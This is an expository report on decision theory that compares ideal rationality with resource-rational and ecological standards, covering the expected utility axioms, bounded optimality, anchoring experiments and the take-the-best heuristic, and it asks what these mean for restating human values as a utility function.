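# Resource-rational and ecological standards as alternatives to ideal rationality in judging human values

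## Ideal rationality and the proposal to restate human values in its terms

Ideal rationality requires an agent's beliefs and preferences to cohere, meaning that they agree with one another, no matter how much time or thought this would take. It is the orthodox standard in decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed alternatives that take an agent's limits into account. The two main ones are resource-rationality, a standard for how well an agent uses limited time and computation, and ecological rationality, a standard for how well a decision rule performs in a given environment.

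People have emotions, drives, half-formed moral intuitions and conflicting preferences. Some writers on ethics and artificial intelligence have asked whether one could turn all of these into the single consistent set of preferences that an ideally rational agent would have. If ideal rationality is the wrong standard for creatures with limited time and mental capacity, it is less clear why their values should take that form.

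### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to find these utilities, using the example of someone who would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show how far apart the three are. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility must also be 3/4. She should therefore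 choose Bangkok over a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff, since 0.6 is less than 0.75, but give up Bangkok for a lottery with a 90% chance.

The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and leaves every choice the same. This is why we can't compare one person's 3/4 with another's. The numbers also don't measure pleasure, although early utilitarians used the word "utility" that way. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, lists five things a utility function can stand for, including pleasure, evolutionary fitness and objective goodness. Here, the numbers only represent preferences a person already has.

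The holiday example assumed that the person values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when an agent's preferences fit that assumption. They do so when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if she likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, then she likes Z at least as much as X.
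- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, then some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: if she likes Y at least as much as X, this does not reverse when both come mixed with the same chance of some further outcome Z.

By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

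All of the axioms are open to dispute. Completeness requires an agent to have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality demands an opinion on every such pair. A common weaker requirement, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows an agent to have gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without breaking the other axioms. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued against transitivity on the grounds that different features can matter in different comparisons. For example, speed might matter when comparing one pair of cars, safety for the next pair, and beauty for the last. John Broome replies that a fully described option cannot become better or worse because of what it is compared with. If the comparison changes something for the agent, that change belongs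 in the description of the option.

Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, the first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people then choose the gamble with the 2,500-dollar prize. No utility function fits both answers. Within each choice, the last 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so they cancel out and leave the same comparison: 34 × u(2,400) against u(0) + 33 × u(2,500). The first answer requires the left side to be larger, and the second requires the opposite. People who give both answers often stand by them after hearing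 the explanation, and decision theorists still disagree about whether the people or the axiom is wrong.

Showing that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms takes an argument beyond the theorem, such as the claim that a trader could drain money from a person with circular preferences. The theorem also gives no grounds for criticising what someone wants, since a person who consistently prefers misery to happiness satisfies all four axioms. In Icard's terms, this is a structural conception of rationality, which is about how attitudes fit together, rather than a substantive one, which is about whether they respond to good reasons. If a person violates an axiom, the theorem implies only that no utility function represents her preferences, and it gives no way to find the function she should have had.

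### The unbounded agent

No physical creature could follow these axioms in every choice it might face. An unbounded agent is an imagined agent that could, because it has unlimited computation, memory and time. It may still not know tomorrow's weather, in which case it gives rain a probability and plans accordingly. But it knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows, a property that philosophers call logical omniscience. The "economic man" of economics textbooks also has complete information about the available options and perfect foresight of their consequences.

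In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to agents who have to supply their own probabilities, and he saw the difficulty in his own theory. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagines a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether allowing for the cost of thinking could improve the theory. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

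Completeness also requires an unbounded agent to have a settled ranking of every outcome in its domain. If that domain covers all possible futures, the agent must rank futures that no human has ever thought about. Its utility function therefore covers far more than a list of what a person wants.

### Restating human values

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory and ethics, describes the project of producing such an object in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He sets out six views about the foundations of value, all of which he finds plausible, that differ over whether there is a right way to carry out the project. He does not argue that it will succeed.

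In this report, the restatement of values means converting what actually motivates humans into a set of preferences that a rational agent could hold. The motivations to be converted, which Dai calls "non-preferences", are emotions, drives, fuzzy moral intuitions, circular preferences, and values that do not concern consequences, such as a refusal to lie whatever the result. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the resulting set of preferences is a utility function.

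On two of Dai's six views, there are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings can discover them. A person therefore has something to aim at beyond her own tangled motives. The other four views, which Dai labels relativist, subjectivist, moral anti-realist and normative anti-realist, drop the assumption that such facts exist.

On the relativist view, his third alternative, no values are right for everyone, but there are facts about how each person should translate her non-preferences into preferences. On the subjectivist view, the fourth, no such facts exist, and a person can only decide, by thinking it over, which preferences she wants her future self to hold. If she would reach the same answer however her thinking went, she can reasonably call that answer her real values, much as accounts of value based on idealised reflection propose. When a reader asked how the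 two views differ, Dai answered that on the relativist view a person could reflect, settle firmly on an answer, and still be wrong.

On the fifth view, moral anti-realism, reflection diverges, so the conclusions a person reaches might depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee beforehand or on the order in which she met the philosophical arguments. There are still facts about rationality, but only agents who are already rational have utility functions that they can call their real values. On the sixth view, normative anti-realism, there are no facts even about rationality. Dai's example is that there might be no decision theory that does better than every other in every situation, and no agreed way to say which is best overall.

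Dai argues for the relativist view by saying it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. This argument seems weak. Logic can show that three beliefs cannot all be true without showing which one to give up, and nobody finds that strange. Evidence can often settle which belief to give up, but the relativist and the subjectivist disagree precisely about whether anything plays the part of evidence for preferences.

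Dai's example of a fact about translation suggests that a method for translating values is far off. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's picture of the world changes so much that the things it valued no longer appear in it, as when someone who cares about souls comes to believe that only physical things exist. Dai wrote in an earlier post, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, that we have "little idea" how to carry a utility function over to the new picture.

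### Three jobs

A much smaller case shows the difficulty. A person has three job offers and scores each from 1 to 3 on pay, interest and closeness to home. Job A scores (3, 2, 1), job B (2, 1, 3) and job C (1, 3, 2). When she compares two jobs, she picks the one that scores higher on more attributes. A beats B on pay and interest, B beats C on pay and closeness, and C beats A on interest and closeness. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them.

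The obvious repair is to give each attribute a weight and add up the weighted scores. The trouble is that the answer depends entirely on the weights:

| Weights on pay, interest, closeness | A | B | C | Order | Original judgement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Three-way tie | All three |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.75 | A, B, C | C over A |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | C, A, B | B over C |
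| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2 | B, C, A | A over B |

No consistent ranking can keep all three of her judgements. Three different rankings each drop exactly one, and each puts a different job first, so changing as little as possible does not settle which ranking to use. Restating her preferences therefore requires choosing weights that her original preferences do not contain.

Dai's four views give different answers here. The relativist holds that there is a correct way to get from this person's motives to a ranking, and that she could get it wrong. The subjectivist holds that her weights are whichever ones she would reliably settle on. The moral anti-realist holds that she might favour pay after one conversation and closeness after another, and that neither answer would be more correct. The normative anti-realist adds that no fact requires her to have a consistent ranking at all.

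The example deliberately leaves out details that a real person could provide. If her preference for C over A is weak and the other two are strong, dropping the weak one looks sensible, but that is itself a rule about how to translate her preferences, and someone would have to defend it. It is also unclear how often people hold such cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality cites work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who found that the experimental evidence commonly confuses preferences that conflict at one moment with preferences that change over time, which involve no contradiction.

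### Simon's complaint

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon raised a more basic objection to the standard in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic man must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently and know the outcomes or their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do or could do this in choices of any complexity. Using chess as an example, he roughly estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for clearly winning positions instead of the best possible move, he could cut the lines he examined to fewer than 100.

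In an example close to the three jobs, Simon describes a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, values with no common denominator. His central claim is that a real organism generally does not know how much effort a search for better options would take, or what weights it would need to combine several kinds of pay-off. He counts the missing weights among the limits on an organism's "knowledge and capabilities", a phrase that can cover two different situations. The person may have weights that she has not managed to work out, in which case more computing power would help her find them. But if she has no weights, it would only let her calculate the consequences of each possible set.

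Simon proposed that organisms make do with aspiration levels, minimum scores that count as good enough. Someone who insists on at least 2 for pay and for interest, and will accept any commute, takes job A. If she insists on 2 for interest and closeness instead, she takes C. She no longer has to weigh pay, interest and closeness against one another, but the aspiration levels now largely determine her choice, as the weights did before. If she insists on 2 for everything, no job passes, and in Simon's model she then either looks for more offers or lowers her aspiration levels.

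Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that it is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures and is not itself a procedure, as a reference article also titled *Decision Theory* explains. Rational people need only choose as if they were maximising expected utility, so their inability to do the calculations is no objection. This answers the charge that the theory misdescribes how people think, but it is less help to a person who cannot find the option that maximises expected utility.

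Simon's later paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* gave this disagreement its vocabulary. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. A salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities could in principle find it by checking every route, but the number of routes soon becomes too large for any computer to check. Simon concluded that there is no point in prescribing a best solution when no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort. The salesman instead needs a good method for finding a good route.

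Judging people by their choices can give a different verdict from judging them by how they reached those choices, even when the calculation is easy. Simon describes experiments in which people are rewarded for correctly predicting each symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up guessing X about as often as it appears, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their choices earn them less than they could have, but looking for a pattern would have helped if the sequence had contained one.

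The two kinds of judgement also differ on the person with three job offers. Her preferences form a cycle, however she arrived at them. Her method of counting the attributes on which each job wins takes a few seconds, needs no weights, and gives a clear answer for any two of these jobs. It fails only when all three offers are open at once.

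## Resource-rationality: the best use of limited computation

Whether counting attributes is a good way to choose between jobs depends on how much better a slower method would do, and on what else the person could do with the extra time it would take. Simon's aspiration levels don't settle this by themselves, because someone still has to decide how high to set them and how long to keep looking. Supporters of resource-rationality have tried to make this trade-off exact.

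### From the cost of deliberation to the best program

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I is the ordinary maximisation of expected utility, and type II also takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating. One of his applications was a chess program that examines possible continuations one at a time. A type II program examines the continuations that lead to the best move it can find in the time available.

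Working out which continuations those are also takes time. Good suggested a simple way to choose them, but it was far from optimal. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that it is hard to see how a type II agent could justify settling for such a shortcut if we look at one decision at a time.

In 1987, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for making the best use of computation, given the problems a system expects and the limits on its reasoning. Russell and Subramanian later gave the term a formal definition. I. J. Good had looked for the best deliberation in each case, but they look for the best program because that is what a designer controls.

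Their definition starts with an architecture M, the fixed machine, and the set L_M of all programs that M can run. E is a set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal program is then

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E),

where "argmax" means the l that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. An ideally rational agent maximises the same quantity over every conceivable way of responding to observations, including ways that no program on M could carry out in time.

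Under tournament rules, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would run out of time before it found the right move. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can run any of about 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best expected score under those rules, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

They could find the best program for much simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the expected rewards from acting on their answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine knows it has 10 seconds, it should run the slowest and most accurate procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time only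 30% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time and earns an expected 0.25, so it is the better choice.

The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths applied this idea to people in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They begin with the mind that would achieve the highest expected utility over a whole lifetime, out of all the minds a given brain could implement. To get something they can calculate, they divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic for a single judgement or decision. A heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the available information or inference. The resource-rational one is

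h*(s₀, B, E) = argmax over h in H_B of { 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }.

The symbols have these meanings:

- B is the person's brain, E is her environment, and H_B is the set of heuristics that B can execute.
- s₀ is her starting point. It consists of o, what she has observed about the world, and b₀, what she already believes.
- "result" is the judgement, decision or change of belief that heuristic h produces, and u(result) is its utility.
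- t_h is the time h takes, and ρ stands for the mental resources it uses or ties up during that time.
- λ is the value, per unit of resource and time, of what she could otherwise have done with them, and "cost" is the total value she gives up.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, given s₀, h, B and E.

Lieder and Griffiths also give a version that replaces the true environment with the information the person has about it from her own experience, other people or evolution. By this standard, she isn't irrational for using a rule that fails in a world she had no reason to expect. Both versions take u as given, so neither can supply the weights missing from the three jobs example.

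The approach has since grown into a research programme in psychology, and *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) covers it at book length.

### Limits as constraints and limits as costs

The formula accounts for the person's limits in two ways. H_B excludes rules her brain cannot run, and the cost term counts against rules she could run only by giving up something else.

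Icard describes two approaches to resource-rationality. He writes the value of a program π as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U is how well the program does its task and C is the penalty for the resources it uses. The "cost-theoretic" approach estimates C for each program, while the "panoramic" approach leaves C out and considers only programs that fit within a fixed budget.

Russell and Subramanian's definition belongs to the panoramic approach. It needs no general penalty for slowness, because a slow program already does badly when letters jam the sorter or the chess clock runs out. Lieder and Griffiths's lifetime version needs no such penalty either. If someone spends an hour choosing a sofa, she has an hour less for everything else, and her lifetime utility already reflects this. Lieder and Griffiths add a cost term only when they divide life into episodes, to account for effects outside the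 episode.

Icard makes a similar point about resources in general. Time has far too many uses to list, and so does ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. Assigning a value to each unit of a resource accounts for the uses we leave out of the comparison. If we could list every possible use of an hour, we could compare the uses directly and wouldn't need a separate value for the hour.

The two kinds of limit can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the person with three job offers only compares two at a time. She may be unable to hold three jobs in mind at once, in which case higher stakes would make no difference. Or she may be able to but find it tiring, in which case she should make the effort when the jobs differ enough. We can't tell which from one choice, but we might find out by raising the stakes.

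*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) points out that when the time and effort of computation become negligible, as they might for a more powerful agent, a model that accounts for them gives the same answers as the ideal solution it started from. On this version, an ideally rational agent is a resource-rational agent that can think without using time or effort.

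### When more thinking is worth it

Griffiths and colleagues also state a rule for how much to think. Let c be a sequence of mental operations, and let b be the belief the agent would hold after carrying it out. Q(s, a) is the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s, which the agent doesn't know for certain. The value of the computation is

VOC(c) = 𝔼[ max over a of 𝔼[Q(s, a) | b] ] − cost(c).

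To calculate this, we go through the beliefs that c might lead to, take the action that would look best under each, and average the expected rewards. Then we subtract the cost of c. If the agent would make the same choice whatever she concluded, she gains nothing by thinking further. She should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in her choice exceeds the cost.

For example, suppose a person chooses between two options by imagining how each would turn out. Each of these mental samples favours the better option with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and she picks the option that most samples favour. The right choice is worth 10 units, the wrong one is worth nothing, and each sample reduces her payoff by 0.3 units. With three samples, she chooses correctly with probability 0.784, the sum of the probability that all three favour the better option (0.7³ = 0.343) and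 the probability that exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441).

| Samples | Chance of the right choice | Expected value of the choice | Cost of sampling | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 7.00 | 0.30 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 7.84 | 0.90 | 6.94 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 8.37 | 1.50 | 6.87 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 8.74 | 2.10 | 6.64 |

Three samples are best, because two more would add 0.53 units of expected value but take away 0.6. She will still choose the worse option more than a fifth of the time, but by the resource-rational standard this isn't a fault in how she decides.

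But she can go wrong by applying the rule to one sample at a time. A second sample alone never helps, because it either agrees with the first and changes nothing or disagrees and leaves her with a tie. A person who considered only whether the next sample was worth taking would therefore stop at one, even though two more together are worth taking. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people look only one step ahead in this way. According to Lieder and Griffiths, the proposal correctly predicted people's suboptimal search for information in a simple experiment.

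She could also do better than any row in the table by keeping a running tally and stopping as soon as one option leads by two. She would then choose correctly 84% of the time, take about 3.4 samples on average, and end up with a net value of 7.41. Three samples are best only among programs that fix the number in advance, so the verdict depends on which programs we think she can run.

Psychologists use a model much like this tally, the drift-diffusion model, for quick perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. The model adds up the difference in evidence between the two answers until it reaches a threshold. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than would earn them the most points per second. By the resource-rational standard, people think for too long in this task, so the standard does not always justify what people do.

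Edward Vul and colleagues asked how many samples an agent should take to get the highest rate of reward over many decisions, and found that the answer was often one. In their analysis, a single sample is best when carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it, and the best number of samples rises with the stakes.

This could explain the guessing experiments Simon described, because an agent that bases each guess on one mental sample would guess X about as often as it appears. But always guessing X would take less thought than drawing a new sample each time, so the explanation works only if we assume the mind makes such guesses by sampling and then ask how many samples are worth drawing. Better support comes from studies in which people moved towards always choosing the better option as payments rose.

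### Anchoring as a trade-off between time and error

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates after a high number than after a low one, an effect called anchoring bias. This looks like a mistake, since the wheel carries no information about the United Nations.

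On the resource-rational account, a person makes such an estimate in four steps:

1. She starts from a number that is already in her mind, the anchor.
2. She considers a small random change to it.
3. If the new number seems more probable given what she knows, she adopts it. If it seems less probable, she may still adopt it, but with a lower chance the less probable it seems.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until further adjustment would cost more than it is worth.

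Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. With enough adjustments, the starting point no longer affects the result. In a simulation that Lieder describes in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, low, medium and high anchors no longer had any influence after 250 adjustments. The best number of adjustments was far smaller, because each one takes the same time but tends to remove less error than the one before.

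A simplified calculation shows why some bias remains. Suppose a person's guess starts 20 units from the truth, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. She loses 1 point for each unit of error left at the end and 1 point for each adjustment. The first adjustment reduces her error by 4 units and the second by 3.2. The seventh reduces it by 1.05, but the eighth would reduce it by only 0.84, which is less than the point she would lose by making it. She should therefore stop after seven, still 4.2 units from the truth. If she lost 2 points for each adjustment, she should stop after four, 8.2 units from the truth.

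The account therefore predicts that people will adjust less when delays are heavily penalized and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this in two experiments. Participants predicted when a man would board a bus, given the timetable and the time he reached the stop. They first saw ten past departures, so everyone had similar information. Each participant did the task under four conditions, which combined a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second with a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error. A prediction could earn at most 100 points, worth one cent in the first experiment.

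For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. Participants supplied their own anchors, which the researchers inferred from the pattern of errors. For the second, the researchers recruited 60 people and kept 43. Before each prediction, these participants said whether the man would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. The delays they predicted averaged 12.1 minutes when the anchor was late and 10.0 minutes when it was early.

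The table shows how far participants moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own anchor | Anchor provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both predictions held in both experiments. The second experiment matters because some psychologists had argued that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves.

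This is good evidence that people respond to the costs of time and error, but weaker evidence that they respond optimally. Other theories also predict that people will take more care when errors cost more. People might, for example, just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, since they tested only two levels of each cost.

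The percentages also don't measure how close people came to the best trade-off. The actual departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have appeared to adjust too little. When participants lost no points for taking time but many for errors, the scoring gave them no reason to stop early. If they did stop early, the model has to include a penalty that the experimenters didn't set, such as mental effort or the loss of the participants' own time.

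### Whether the model can fit any behaviour

When nobody can observe the costs of computation, the modeller has a lot of freedom in choosing them. In the sampling example, three samples are best if each costs between about 0.26 and 0.42 units. If someone takes five, we can set the cost at 0.2, and if she takes one, we can set it at 0.5. Any odd number of samples is optimal at some cost. If changing the cost isn't enough, we can also change which mental operations we assume she can use.

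In Lieder and Griffiths's method, a researcher describes the problem a person faces, proposes which operations the person's mind might use and the time and computation each would take, derives the best algorithm under those assumptions, and compares it with behaviour. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Griffiths and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind, John Anderson's rational analysis, had no rule for when to stop revising. They expect the lack of such a rule to concern critics such as Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, whose 2012 paper referred to "just-so stories" in its title.

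Icard replies that researchers have less freedom than it seems. They often estimate from data how much a unit of time or energy is worth, but they have to use the same conversion rate for every program. Suppose we infer a cost of 0.3 per sample from someone who takes three samples when the prize is 10 units. If we raise the prize to 20, the best number of samples is seven. If she still takes three, the model is wrong. This tests the model as long as the researchers don't re-estimate the cost after seeing the new result.

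Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, argues that a gap between optimal and actual behaviour can be useful evidence, because it could reveal an unknown limit of the mind. He compares the method to research on gravity after Newton, in which gaps between predicted and observed motions led astronomers to details they had missed.

A psychologist who infers a memory limit from someone's choices needs an independent check, such as a separate memory test, because the inferred limit may not exist. Astronomers have made this kind of mistake. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led them to Neptune, which they then saw through a telescope, but similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit led them to look for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

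New predictions are more convincing than good fits to existing data. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best strategies in a task where participants choose between bets and have to click to reveal each payoff. The search found a previously undescribed heuristic, in which people check only each bet's payoff under the most probable outcome and take the first bet whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this heuristic on the kinds of problems for which it was optimal. But Lieder estimates that people's choices in such tasks were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

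How much the objection matters depends on what we use the theory for. Lieder and Griffiths call resource-rationality "a methodological device" and say they did not design it as a new standard for judging people, but Lieder's précis presents it as a realistic normative standard. A device for building models can be useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational. To judge a person fairly by this standard, however, we need evidence of her limits that doesn't assume she makes the best use of them, because that assumption rules out in advance that she could be irrational.

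### Whether anyone can find the best program

Lieder and Griffiths say that bounded optimality is "attainable by its very definition", because the best program is always one the machine can run. But a program the machine can run may still be hard to find. Icard reports an objection from Iris van Rooij and colleagues that finding the resource-optimal strategy is often as hard as solving the original problem. Simon's complaint about prescribing solutions that nobody can find seems to apply here too.

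Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never have to solve the formula themselves. They believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good rule for most decisions. This avoids a regress in which a person must first decide how to decide, but the problem may still be intractable. Icard reports that Patricia Rich and colleagues argue that a problem too hard for an individual to solve can also be too hard for evolution.

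Lieder and Griffiths accept that we shouldn't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. Some results they report suggest that people can do well without finding the best program. In one set of planning tasks, people agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time, but achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent. Researchers can calculate such percentages only for tasks small enough that they can find the optimum, and the objection concerns larger problems, where we can't tell how close people come.

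Russell and Subramanian offer a more forgiving standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, on sufficiently complex problems, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. A programmer therefore doesn't have to find the single best program.

Icard replies that the formula describes how an outside observer would assess an agent, and is not an instruction for the agent to maximise anything. Sometimes the observer will conclude that she should act without deliberating at all. An observer can also compare two methods without knowing the best one. In the sampling example, stopping at a lead of two beats always taking three samples, 7.41 to 6.94, even if some third method would beat both. The intractability objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that human minds are optimal than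 against using the standard to compare the methods people have.

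## Ecological rationality: rules judged by how well they fit an environment

By the resource-rational standard, a person should ignore information when using it takes more time and effort than it is worth. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd argue that ignoring information can also make her answers more accurate. This depends on her environment, meaning the range of cases she has to judge and how the clues she can see relate to the truth in those cases.

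Herbert Simon compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the person's ability to compute and the other is the structure of her environment. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000) take this to mean, in *Ecological rationality and its contents*, that people decide badly when the two blades do not match. A psychologist who looks only at the mind may therefore mistake a good rule for a bad one, because she has not seen the conditions that suit it.

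Gigerenzer and Todd's research group in Berlin built a programme on this idea. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe its four stages. The researchers write a heuristic down precisely enough to run on a computer, work out which environments suit it, test it on real data, and check whether people use it. They call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment. What counts is how accurate and fast it is and how few facts it needs, and not whether the resulting choices cohere. (In a literature review, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found little evidence that incoherence costs people anything.)

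Todd and Gigerenzer give the example of three questions that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed for sorting heart attack patients. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the doctor treats him as high risk. If it isn't and he is younger than 62.5, he is low risk. If he is older, his risk category depends on whether his heart is beating abnormally fast. The doctor ignores every other measurement, yet she classifies patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods. Todd and Gigerenzer add that finding the right three questions can take a lot of computation.

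### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced the programme's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, in 1996. It is for judging which of two options scores higher on something we can't yet observe, such as which of two teams will win a match. The clues, or cues, might include the teams' positions in the league. A person who uses take-the-best follows three rules:

1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
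2. Stop at the first cue that favours one option over the other.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours.

The validity of a cue is v = C/(C + W), where C is the number of past cases in which it favoured the right option and W is the number in which it favoured the wrong one. Cases in which it favoured neither don't count.

Suppose a person has watched five football matches and noted which team each cue favoured. The pattern below comes from a small example in Parpart, Jones and Love's *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, with football labels added.

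| Match | League position | Recent goals | Last result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second team | Second team | Level | Second team |
| 2 | Second team | First team | First team | Second team |
| 3 | Second team | Level | Level | First team |
| 4 | First team | First team | First team | First team |
| 5 | First team | First team | Second team | First team |
| Validity | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/3 | |

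In the sixth match, the first team is higher in the league, but the second team has scored more goals recently and did better in its last match. Using take-the-best, she looks at league position, picks the first team and stops. If the teams had been level in the league, she would have compared recent goals. Someone who counted the cues on each side would have picked the second team by two to one. Psychologists call this method tallying, and the person with three job offers used it to compare them.

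A third method is to give each cue a weight and add up the weights on each side. This can't do better than take-the-best if the best weights are non-compensatory, meaning that each one is larger than the sum of all the later ones. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives the example of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The last three add up to 7/8, so they can never outweigh the first. As long as the cues are yes-or-no and she looks at them in the right order, take-the-best then always gives the same answer as the weighted sum. If the best weights were 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the second and third cues together could outweigh the first, and she would sometimes go wrong by stopping early.

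Two other conditions guarantee agreement. One is dominance, where one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The other, cumulative dominance, is looser. For example, if one option has only the first cue in its favour and the other has only the second, the option with the first cue wins under any weights that rank that cue higher.

Özgür Şimşek checked 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, ecology and business to see how often at least one of the three conditions held. According to Gigerenzer, the median was 90% of pairwise comparisons, or 97% when she turned every cue into a yes-or-no cue. Weighing all the cues would therefore rarely have changed the answer. But these figures measure agreement with a weighted sum, so they don't show how often both methods were wrong, or whether a person with little experience would have found the right order.

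### Why less information can mean better predictions

Agreement explains how take-the-best can match a weighted sum, but a rule that ignores information can also do better. Suppose the person with the job offers wants to know how long one of the commutes takes. Each day it takes either 20 or 40 minutes, with equal probability, so the true average is 30. She could try the journey a few times and average the results, or she could ignore her own trips and assume 35 minutes, which is typical for her city.

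We can score each method by its squared error, averaged over all the sets of trips she might happen to make. Statisticians divide this into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average of the method's estimates is from the truth. Variance measures how much the estimates change from one sample to another. Predicting a single journey adds a third source of error, the day-to-day noise that no method can remove. Assuming 35 minutes has a bias of 5 and no variance, so its squared error is always 25. Averaging the trips has no bias, but its variance is 100 divided by the number of trips.

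| Trips tried | Error from assuming 35 minutes | Error from averaging the trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
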